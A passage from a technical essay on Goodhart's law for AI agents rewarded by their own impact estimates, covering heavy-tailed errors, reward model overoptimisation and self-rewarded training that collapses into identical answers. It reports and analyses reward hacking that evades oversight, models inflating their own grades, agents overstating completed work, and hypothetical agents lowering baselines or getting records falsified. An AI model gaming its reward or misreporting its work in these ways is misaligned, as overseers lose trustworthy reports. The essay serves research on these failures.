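so a very demanding agent does no better than one that picks plans at random. The name "catastrophic" drew an objection from a reader of the earlier post, who pointed out that ending up where you started isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They also class their result as regressional, because the error is independent noise, and they consider extremal Goodhart the more important problem overall.

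The relationship between estimate and impact can turn negative before it returns to the starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed this for true values between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, whose probability density falls as $x^{-\beta}$. If $\beta = 4$, errors above $x$ average $1.5x$. If a plan needs an estimate of at least 10 to pass, a worthless plan passes only with an error of at least 10, so the worthless plans that pass have an average estimate of 15. A plan with an impact of 1 needs an error of only 9, so its average estimate after passing is $1 + 13.5 = 14.5$, which is lower than the average for the worthless plans.

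A high overall correlation $\rho$ between measure and goal offers little protection in this setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the reversal can start when the selected fraction falls below $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$. With a correlation of 0.99, that is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% without a reversal would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal has a heavy tail of its own, the reversal may not start until the selected fraction is much smaller. In one of their examples, it appeared only when about one in four million was selected. With normal errors there is no reversal, although the correlation among the selected plans falls slowly towards zero.

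The error in an agent's estimate of its own impact could have a heavy tail if the agent estimates a quantity such as lives saved. Such an estimate often multiplies several uncertain numbers, and a misplaced decimal point changes the result tenfold. A grade between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy-tailed error, because the error can never exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. A cap on estimated impact is therefore useful against rare unintentional errors, but by the dominance lemma, an agent that writes its own report will still claim the maximum.

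Designers often try to limit damage from bad rewards by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model exceeds a score of $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. If the model changes so that it scores a million once in 100,000 answers, its average score rises by about 10. The divergence is only about $10^{-5}\ln(10^{-5}/10^{-12}) \approx 0.00016$, because the original model already exceeded a million with probability $10^{-12}$. If the original scores had followed a standard normal distribution, scores that high would have been far rarer, and the same change would have produced a divergence of about 5 million.

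In tests by Kwa and colleagues, the rewards from two reward models seemed to have thin tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. They calculated that a model producing the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The tests used small and medium-sized open models, and they measured the rewards rather than the errors, so they give only indirect evidence about the errors.

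### Errors that depend on the true impact

Independence is the least plausible assumption in these results. An agent may well make its largest errors about its worst plans, and Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

Reducing only some of an estimator's errors can do harm. Thomas and Kwa imagine plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. Their estimator is exact for values beyond ±1 and adds a normal error with variance 4 to values between −1 and 1. As the estimate needed to pass rises, nearly all the plans that pass are ordinary ones, with values between −1 and 1, that had lucky errors, because these are far more common than excellent plans. The average true value of the plans that pass approaches a limit of 1, rather than 0 as Thomas and Kwa guessed, because the better ordinary plans need less luck. If the estimator had been equally noisy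 about every plan, the average would have kept rising.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, replaced the independence assumption with specific kinds of dependence. They distinguish four outcomes as selection becomes stricter:

- No Goodhart: the estimate stays positively correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
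- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal approaches its minimum.

For normal distributions, let $a$ be the variance of the true impact, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, which is negative when worse plans tend to have larger overestimates. For a high bar $m$, they found

$$\mathbb{E}[I\mid \hat I>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The fraction is one half when $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, as in the 100-campaign example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that impact varies more than error. This guarantees that $a+c$ is positive, so the outcome is benign.

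That assumption matters when an agent estimates its own impact. Suppose $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, so the errors are large and the agent overestimates its bad plans most. The fraction becomes $-0.5/2=-0.25$, so raising the bar by 4 lowers the average true impact by 1, even without heavy tails. An agent that gives all its work nearly the same grade has $c=-a$, so selecting its highest-graded work gains nothing. The language models trained on their own grades came close to grading this way.

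Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case of the strong law, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where $b$ now describes the shape of the error's tail and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. Surprisingly, the goal shrinks faster when the tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the worst case, in which the error tail is heaviest for the most harmful plans. Stricter selection can then make the average outcome worse without limit, even when the errors average zero at every level of true value.

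### Overoptimisation in 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of these effects in language models. Because human ratings were expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

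One method generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, much as a forecast agent keeps the plan with the highest forecast. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

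Gao and colleagues linked $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy. If the errors are normally distributed, this effect cannot make the gold score fall, so they attributed the decline, and most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. By their calculation, retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimisation would reduce the loss from $\beta$ but would not change the regressional part.

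Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their formulas might break down for stronger models. Their reasoning is less reassuring for today's frontier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes reward hacking in coding environments as well documented in these models. It also cites a 2025 study in which some ways of overseeing a model's process led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to detect. Hacking that changes to escape oversight is closer to the manipulation Gao and colleagues had in mind than passing a badly written test, which only exploits a gap in the proxy.

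### Changing the estimate without changing the outcome

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate causal Goodhart with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, but umbrellas don't cause rain. Unlike regressional and extremal Goodhart, causal Goodhart requires no noise or unusual conditions, only someone who acts on the wrong part of the causal structure.

Suppose the reminder agent's estimator compares 1,000 patients who got a reminder with 1,000 who didn't. Half of the 2,000 patients have already booked an appointment. Of the patients with a booking, 95% get vaccinated with or without a reminder. Of those without a booking, 25% get vaccinated if left alone and 45% if reminded.

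| Who gets the reminders | Vaccinated among the reminded | Vaccinated among the others | Estimated impact | True impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients chosen at random | 700 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| The 1,000 with a booking | 950 | 250 | 700 | 0 |
| The 1,000 without a booking | 450 | 950 | −500 | 200 |

The comparison is accurate as long as reminders are assigned at random. Once the agent chooses recipients to raise the estimate, the comparison reflects which patients it chose. The most useful campaign then gets the lowest estimate, and the useless one gets the highest. Including more patients would not fix this, because the same gap would appear in a group of any size.

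Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of causal intervention, and each has a counterpart here:

- Shared cause. Patients who are in close touch with their clinic tend both to answer messages and to get vaccinated. If the agent signs everyone up to the clinic's app, both may increase, but the number of answers will no longer say much about who gets vaccinated.
- Intermediary. The estimate depends on the clinic's records, which depend on actual vaccinations. An agent that persuades staff to record bookings as vaccinations changes the records and the estimate, but not the number of people with the vaccine.
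- Metric manipulation. The agent writes 300 in its report instead of 100.

The agent can also raise its estimated impact by changing the baseline. If the estimator takes its baseline from a neighbouring district, the agent could persuade the clinics there to put off 100 appointments until after the count. The baseline would drop from 800 to 700, and the estimated impact would rise from 100 to 200. Nobody would have falsified a record, and an audit of the agent's own district would find nothing wrong.

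Demski and Garrabrant see no way to avoid causal Goodhart except to get counterfactuals right. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under a different action. An estimate of impact is such a claim, so an estimator can't avoid the problem by choosing a different measure. In the table, random assignment solves the problem, but only if the agent doesn't control the assignment.

### Who the adversary is

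Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In adversarial misalignment, the agent takes advantage of a selection it knows the regulator will make. A contractor who knows that a funder picks the projects with the highest estimates can put forward those of its favourite projects that happen to have inflated ones. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by paying for the metric. The name comes from a story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to kill. In their notation the agent's goal changes from $G_A$ to

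$$G_A + M_R$$

where $M_R$ is the regulator's metric. A designer who rewards an agent for its estimated impact does exactly this.

The adversarial variant can therefore apply between the designer and the agent for any self-made reward, even if neither intends harm. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent acts against its own interests because of what other agents do, whether or not anyone is malicious. It is less clear whether the policy and the estimator inside a single system can also be adversaries.

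Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that wants accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may decide to fool the first. They concede that treating the parts as agents with their own goals isn't very realistic, but a search through a rich enough space of strategies is bound to include some adversarial ones, even if nobody designed an adversary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper directly supplies its training signal. Training can then steer the main system towards whatever the helper overrates, even if no part of the system intends this.

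On the other hand, adversaries must have conflicting goals. When one network writes both the answer and the grade, and the grade is the reward for both, no part of the network gains from accuracy. The policy doesn't have to fool the estimator, because training rewards the estimator for being wrong. Manheim has also argued, in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that every multi-agent failure is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, we can identify the adversary that set off a failure without knowing how the failure works.

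The better test is what each part is rewarded for. If the estimator learns to match real outcomes while the policy learns to get high estimates, their training objectives conflict, and it makes sense to strengthen the estimator against the policy. If both learn from the same estimate, their objectives conflict only with the designer's, not with each other, so a more capable estimator offers no protection.

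Forecast agents are a harder case because the estimator only ranks plans inside the agent. A commenter on Turner's companion essay on grader-optimization, *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, objected that the argument confused this kind of grader with an external one, which an agent's actions could manipulate. Turner replied that the essay was only about the internal grader. Such an agent can still end up with a plan that the grader overrates if it searches through enough plans.

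Another commenter doubted that a sensible agent would generate every plan and take the highest-rated one, since it could foresee that it would end up with a plan that fooled it. A third reader compared the agent to charitable funders, who receive some proposals written to exploit them and respond by making their evaluation tougher. Turner answered that funders have to deal with the applicants who exist, whereas someone designing a system from scratch can leave such applicants out. An agent would give up this kind of search or toughen its evaluation only if it wanted real impact rather than a high forecast.

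### Goodhart's law or only wireheading

Goodhart's law might not apply to an agent whose reward is its own estimate of its impact. If the designer rewards that estimate from the start, there may never have been a statistical regularity to collapse. In that case the estimate was never a proxy for anything, and the failure would simply be wireheading.

This fits a newly built agent better than a language model. A trained model may begin by giving good answers somewhat higher grades than bad ones. If training on those grades then drives every grade to the maximum, a real relationship between grades and quality has collapsed, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect. Their example of metric manipulation is a teacher who changes students' grades. They class this as causal if the teacher is the regulator, and as a cobra effect if the teacher works for a regulator who rewards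 high grades. A self-grading agent is in the same position as the employed teacher.

Demski and Garrabrant do not settle which type of Goodhart's law wireheading falls under. It could be extremal, since ordinary actions don't tamper with the reward but the highest-scoring ones tend to. It could be causal, since tampering breaks the link between the reward and the behaviour people wanted. They also allow that it might be a fifth type, or something else. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes that wireheading is adversarial Goodhart by an agent with so much influence over the reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than achieving the goal. It also raises the question of whether executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, belong in the same category, since bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged them to inflate their statements.

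Goodhart's law and wireheading can both apply to the same case, such as an agent giving its own bad work a grade of 1. Goodhart's law describes what happens to the relationship between estimate and impact, while wireheading describes where the agent intervenes. The choice of term matters mostly for the remedy, because a better measure does not help against wireheading.

The table applies the four variants to the three forms of self-made reward.

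| Reward | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Affects honest reports when the agent picks its best-looking result | A report can exceed anything previously observed, up to any cap | The main danger: the agent writes a higher number or chooses a lower baseline | A cobra effect between designer and agent |
| The agent's later belief | Small if the agent updates correctly and remembers every comparison it tried | Likely if the agent reaches situations its model doesn't cover | The main danger: the agent alters its memory or the evidence it will see | Possible inside the agent if one part gains by misleading another that aims at accuracy |
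| The agent's forecast | Affects even an honest agent whenever it picks the highest of several noisy forecasts without correction | A main danger, which grows as the agent searches more unusual plans | Occurs if the agent's model mistakes a correlation for a cause | Arises if the agent seeks high forecasts for their own sake, or training rewards them |

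## Language models trained on their own judgement

Africa and Ting rewarded two models with the grades the models gave themselves, and the models learned to inflate those grades. Other researchers have trained language models on their own judgement and seen real improvement, at least for a while. In most of these experiments, the reward came from agreement among many of the model's answers or from a frozen copy of the model acting as judge, so the model couldn't simply write down its own score.

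### Why developers use self-judgement

Training a model on maths problems usually requires a label, meaning the true answer, for each problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people can't supply judgements fast enough as models write longer solutions and act over more steps. When problems reach expert difficulty, the people checking the solutions may need a model's help to find the errors. Tasks such as creative writing have no single right answer to use as a label.

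Self-judgement can help because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that (7 × 3) − 2 = 19 is quick.

A model can also check an answer by solving the same problem many times and taking a vote. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer every other time. The right answer then wins a vote among 32 attempts about 87% of the time. If the mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers, the right one almost always wins. In both cases the vote is more accurate than a single attempt, and training can move single attempts towards it.

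### Self-rewarded training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, turned this vote into a reward. Their method, self-rewarded training, repeats four steps:

1. Draw 16 problems and have the model write 32 solutions to each.
2. Treat the most common final answer to each problem as correct.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches that one, and 0 otherwise.
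4. Update the model once so that rewarded solutions become more likely, and use the updated model for the next 16 problems.

The average reward on a problem is therefore the share of solutions that agree with the majority. True answers play no part in it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of maths problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past papers of the American AIME competition, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers. They tested all the resulting models on competition problems from outside the training sets.

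On MATH and AIME, self-rewarded training matched training on true answers, within statistical uncertainty. At its peak, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy, whichever set it used. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the final performance reached with true answers, and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

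The model's self-reward jumped as its accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, it answered problems with incoherent text followed by the same final answer, 1. Identical answers always earn the maximum reward, whether or not they are correct. Training on MATH also led to collapse, but only after more than two passes through its problems. The match with true answers therefore depended partly on when training stopped.

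In early stopping, the developer measures the model's accuracy during training on a small set of problems with true answers, and keeps the version that scores best. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a small set was enough to choose which version to keep.

Two changes also made training more stable without using true answers. One was to collect the original model's votes on every problem once and keep them fixed, which gave similar accuracy without the collapse. The other was to train only on the third of DAPO where the original model's answers agreed most. Accuracy held up for three passes, perhaps because agreement soon reached about 90% and left little reward to gain from more agreement.

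### Why the most common answer takes over

A short proof shows why rewarding the majority answer pushes its probability towards 1. The version in He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, starts with a single problem, on which the model gives the majority answer with probability $p$. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. The best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of every rewarded solution by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

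$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Dividing $p'$ by $1-p'$ gives the odds of the majority answer:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is greater than 1. After $k$ rounds the odds have been multiplied by $e^{k/\beta}$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases, so $p$ approaches 1 whether or not the majority answer is correct.

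Suppose each round doubles the odds. The table shows two problems. At the start, the model answers problem A correctly 60% of the time. It answers problem B correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 15% of the time.

| Round | A: correct answer | B: common wrong answer | B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 45% | 40% |
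| 1 | 75% | 62% | 28% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Training makes the model almost always right on A and almost always wrong on B. The self-reward approaches 1 on both, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell the improvement from the failure.

The calculation assumes that every round reaches the best policy for its objective, whereas real training takes smaller steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for small steps, but its last stage has a gap. They argue that the majority answer's probability, $p$, must approach 1 because it keeps rising and can't exceed 1. But a sequence such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775, ... can keep rising without ever passing 0.8. The gap is easy to close in the simplest model, where each answer has its own adjustable score. There, the push on the majority answer's score is proportional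 to $p(1-p)$, so it can approach zero only if $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Both proofs also assume that the same answer wins every vote. This is reasonable for A if its wrong answers are scattered, but not for B. With 32 samples, the common wrong answer on B wins only about 62% of the first votes. If the correct answer won the first vote instead and its odds doubled, it would lead the wrong answer by 57% to 32% and win the next vote about 94% of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on chance when updates are large, but with small updates the chance differences between votes tend to average out. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that if each update follows the average result of all possible votes, the answer that starts out most common always takes over.

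Some training algorithms also penalise minority answers more heavily as the majority grows. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows this for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 31 of 32 solutions agree, each of the 31 gets a score of about +0.18 and the other gets about −5.6, even if it is the only correct one.

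### Why every problem ends with the same answer

The proof treats each problem separately. It explains why accuracy rises at first but not why it collapses. Suppose a training set has eight problems like A and two like B. Average accuracy starts at 56% and rises towards 80%, the share of problems where the correct answer was initially the most common one. By this reasoning it should stay there. Shafayat and colleagues' model did much worse, because it gave the same answer to unrelated problems.

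He et al. trained a small model by majority vote for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. The model collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but not on sets of 128 or fewer. With four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, accuracy also rose and then fell. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short answers, since multiplying fewer probabilities gives a larger product. Rewarding low uncertainty about each word led to repetition. Careful tuning only delayed the decline, to about 1,000 steps in the most stable case.

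*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of size with a simple model of $N$ yes-or-no problems. The network has a separate adjustable score for each problem, plus one that all the problems share, such as a general leaning towards "yes". At the start, half the problems lean towards yes and half lean towards no. Each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, so each takes longer to settle on an answer when there are more problems. But the shared score changes at every step.

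If chance tips the shared score slightly towards yes, a few more votes come out as yes, and those votes push it further. This feedback weakens as problems settle. With three answers per vote, the average push towards yes on a problem with probability $p$ of yes is

$$F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is largest, at about 0.096, when $p$ is about 79%. Undecided problems, with $p$ between 21% and 79%, amplify a shared leaning, and settled ones dampen it. A larger training set keeps problems undecided for longer, which gives the leaning more time to take over. By the time the problems settle, it has grown by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, where

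$$\Lambda=\lambda^2 N\ln\frac{0.096}{F(p_0)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the initial probability of each problem's favoured answer, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared score affects each problem. In Ding's simulations, collapse began once $\Lambda$ passed about 2.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, this happens at about 500 problems when $p_0$ is 62%, and at about 1,900 when $p_0$ is 70%. When $p_0$ is above 79%, a small shared leaning dies away however many problems there are.

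Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism more than the formula's ability to predict when a real network will fail.

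A model can improve early in training even when the votes it learns from are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, and trained a model on those votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, but the model's accuracy on two outside competitions had improved. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, an explanation He et al. cite from earlier work.

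### A model that judges its own solutions

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, whereas a judge can assess a single solution. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen 2.5 7B judge its own solutions, a method called RLSR. The judge was a copy of the model that stayed fixed while the solver trained. It saw the problem and the solver's final answer, but no explanation that might have persuaded it, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

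On Countdown, the researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions. With the most explicit version, the solver improved by about 20% over its starting performance, much like a solver trained with a program that checked the arithmetic. With the other three, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers at first, but the solver later found wrong answers that the judge accepted. Self-reward then diverged from true reward, and the solver did poorly when tested. The researchers could see which instructions had failed because a program can check Countdown answers exactly.

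On a set of simple integration problems, the solver improved even though the judge rejected about 10% of correct answers and accepted about 10% of incorrect ones. With those error rates, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and an incorrect one gets 0.1, so training favours correct answers. But if the solver finds one kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts 95% of the time, that answer gets a higher average reward than a correct one. A judge's average error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be during training. On the integration problems, the judge gradually accepted a larger share of wrong answers.

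Simonds and colleagues also had the model generate its own practice problems. After training on these, it scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus competition. They report an 8% improvement over the original model. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 questions, so a difference of one percentage point means little. Progress then levelled off, probably because the judge never improved.

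In another test, GPT-4o judged a solver that was better at integration than it was. The solver's score rose from 50% to 67%, so a judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the model it judges. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the smaller judge. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at catching them.

Experiments on small models can't settle that question, and apart from GPT-4o, the language models in this work mostly had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. He and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the starting model. One Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout, while its base model had collapsed by step 200. Stronger models might take longer to collapse, at least on tasks where their most common answers are right.

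### What self-rewarding converges to

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can make up for a poor start. In their model, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, $\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$. With a penalty for moving away from the current model, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

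where, in their notation, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them.

If all the remaining 15% in problem B belongs to a single answer, the first round raises the common wrong answer from 45% to 53% and the correct one from 40% to 42%, while the third answer's share falls. The correct answer's share then falls too, and after five rounds it has 2% and the wrong answer has 98%.

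Fu and colleagues measure how uncertain a model is by its condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response. If that response always has a probability of 60%, $\kappa$ is about 1.7. If it has ten words, each with a probability of one half, $\kappa$ is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A single round of training on $n$ samples can fail on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, so an uncertain model may gain little from it. Over many rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

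The theory assumes that the model class contains the best policy for the training objective. It also assumes that, in every round, the probability of the most likely response never drops below some fixed level and its lead over the runner-up never disappears. With these last two conditions, the theory assumes some of the stability in advance.

The theory counts a single round as a failure on a prompt if the model's favourite response ends up with a probability of one half or less. This definition doesn't depend on the true answer, so the model in the example has succeeded on problem B once it gives the wrong answer a probability of 98%. The theory therefore explains how a model becomes consistent. Whether the model also becomes more accurate depends on how often its favourite answers were right at the start.

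Co-rewarding tries to make agreement better evidence of correctness by adding a second vote on a reworded version of the problem. In the form that He and colleagues give, the reward for an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ with rewording $x'$ is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y=\mathrm{maj}(x)]+\mathbf{1}[y=\mathrm{maj}(x')]$$

where $\mathrm{maj}$ is the majority answer, and each term is 1 if $y$ matches it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a misleading phrase causes the common mistake on problem B. Without the phrase, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and makes that mistake 20% of the time. The correct answer then wins about 38% of votes on the original and nearly all votes on the rewording, so it earns about 1.4 on average. The mistake earns about 0.6. Training now favours the correct answer, which the original vote alone would have tended to suppress. Co-rewarding can't correct a mistake that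 survives the rewording, though, and a model that answers 1 to everything still earns the full reward of 2.

Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps already point towards the final answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this was true of 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% of those in incorrect ones. One model trained this way scored 68.2% on a standard maths test, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 67.4% for GRPO with true answers. The rewards also stayed accurate for longer than with majority voting, but training lasted only one pass through the problems. If a model settled on an answer before it began to reason, its steps could point towards that answer just as consistently.

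### Agreement about impact

The accuracy figures in these experiments all measure whether answers are correct, using an answer key or an exact check. Neither exists for the baseline in an impact estimate.

Suppose the reminder agent estimates its baseline 32 times. In 20 attempts it uses last year's figures, when the vaccine was scarce, and gets 600. In the other 12 it uses a neighbouring district and gets the true figure of 800. The majority answer is 600, so the agent reports an impact of 300 instead of 100, and training on that answer teaches it to rely on last year's figures. Further attempts would probably repeat the error. Arithmetic slips can produce many different wrong answers, but a convenient, misleading source biases every attempt that uses it in the same direction.

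Checking an impact estimate is also no longer much easier than producing one, because a judge assessing the baseline has to answer the same question the agent did. If the judge is a frozen copy of the agent, it is likely to rate the same comparison year as reasonable.

Existing agents overstate their success in ways that voting could reinforce. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, about 87% of the reports disclosed no gap, although only 32% of the reviews were complete. The result of a vote among 32 such reports would almost always be that nothing was missing. Smyth and colleagues didn't train agents on votes like this, but a reward for agreement would have penalised the minority of agents that admitted leaving files unread.

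Early stopping is also harder to apply to impact, because it depends on a small set of cases with known answers. For the reminder agent, those would have to be campaigns in which someone other than the agent had randomly chosen which patients got reminders.

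## Separating the estimator from the agent it rewards

Voting among an agent's own answers can't correct a baseline that the agent usually gets wrong, so a designer may try separation instead. Separation is any arrangement in which no estimate that the agent controls sets its reward. The word covers at least four different things:

- Ignoring the self-estimate. The reminder agent still reports its impact, but its reward comes from something else, such as the clinics' register.
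- Estimating twice. The agent chooses a campaign with one estimate, and a second estimate determines how much the choice was worth.
- Decoupling feedback from action. A supervisor rates a possible action drawn separately from the one the agent takes.
- Using another judge. Another model, or a person, decides how good the agent's work was.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
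| Ignoring the self-estimate | Causal: writing a higher number no longer raises the reward | All four variants in whatever reward replaces the estimate, and indirect reasons to inflate |
| Estimating twice | Regressional, if the two estimates have independent errors | Extremal errors that both estimates share, and any causal or adversarial change that affects both |
| Decoupling feedback from action | Causal: tampering that raises every rating equally | The supervisor's own mistakes, and tampering that raises only the rating of the tampering action |
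| Using another judge | Causal: the agent can't set the number directly | Regressional and extremal errors in the judge, and adversarial pressure to find what the judge overrates |

None of these guarantees independence, which requires that an estimator's errors don't depend on what the agent shows or tells it.

The easiest option to arrange is leaving the self-estimate out of the reward. Africa and Ting did this in their Honest condition, where the grades for summaries were still much too high. Training then doesn't reward the agent for inflating its estimate or for making it accurate, so any bias the agent started with can remain. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a bias of this kind in models' predictions of how often an AI system would behave in a certain way, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions were more flattering when the question was about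 the model itself.

### Estimating twice

An agent can avoid the optimizer's curse, the upward bias in the highest of many noisy forecasts, by choosing with one forecast and valuing the choice with another. In the example with 100 campaigns, suppose each campaign has two forecasts with independent errors, and the agent runs the campaign with the highest first forecast. That forecast averages 3.55, while the second forecast for the same campaign averages 1.77, which is also the campaign's average true impact.

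This is the double estimator that van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010). Let $\mu^A_i$ and $\mu^B_i$ be two independent, unbiased estimates of the value of option $i$, let $X_i$ be its actual outcome, and let $a^*$ be the option that the first set of estimates ranks highest. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu^B_{a^*}] = \mathbb{E}[X_{a^*}] \le \max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$$

The second estimate is right on average about the chosen option, but that option may not be the best. The best of the 100 campaigns has an average impact of 2.51, but the agent's choice still averages only 1.77.

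Overestimation does more damage when an agent learns from its own estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the agent estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to its highest estimate for the actions available next, discounted because that value comes later. An error in one estimate therefore spreads to others. At a discount factor of 0.95, an overstatement of \$1 in every update can build up to \$20.

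Van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette. The simulated player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than \$22, or at about \$9.60 with a different schedule of learning rates. Double Q-learning kept two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences, and used each to value the actions that the other ranked highest. Its estimates approached the true values much sooner.

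The agent could also use the second forecast to choose a campaign. If it ranks the 100 campaigns by the average of both forecasts, the winner's true impact averages 2.05 instead of 1.77. But the winner's two forecasts then average 3.07, and no unused forecast remains to correct that figure. Shah and Li (2026) proved in *Holdout Best-of-N* that this trade-off is unavoidable in general. If a selector uses all the available scores, no calculation from those scores alone can give an exactly unbiased estimate of the winner's value for every possible distribution of errors. Holding back even one score per option makes an unbiased estimate possible, but only for the winner chosen without the held-back scores.

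The agent can instead use both forecasts to choose among all 100 campaigns, then commission a third forecast for the winner only. This takes 201 forecasts rather than 300, and it combines the better choice with an unbiased estimate of the winner's value.

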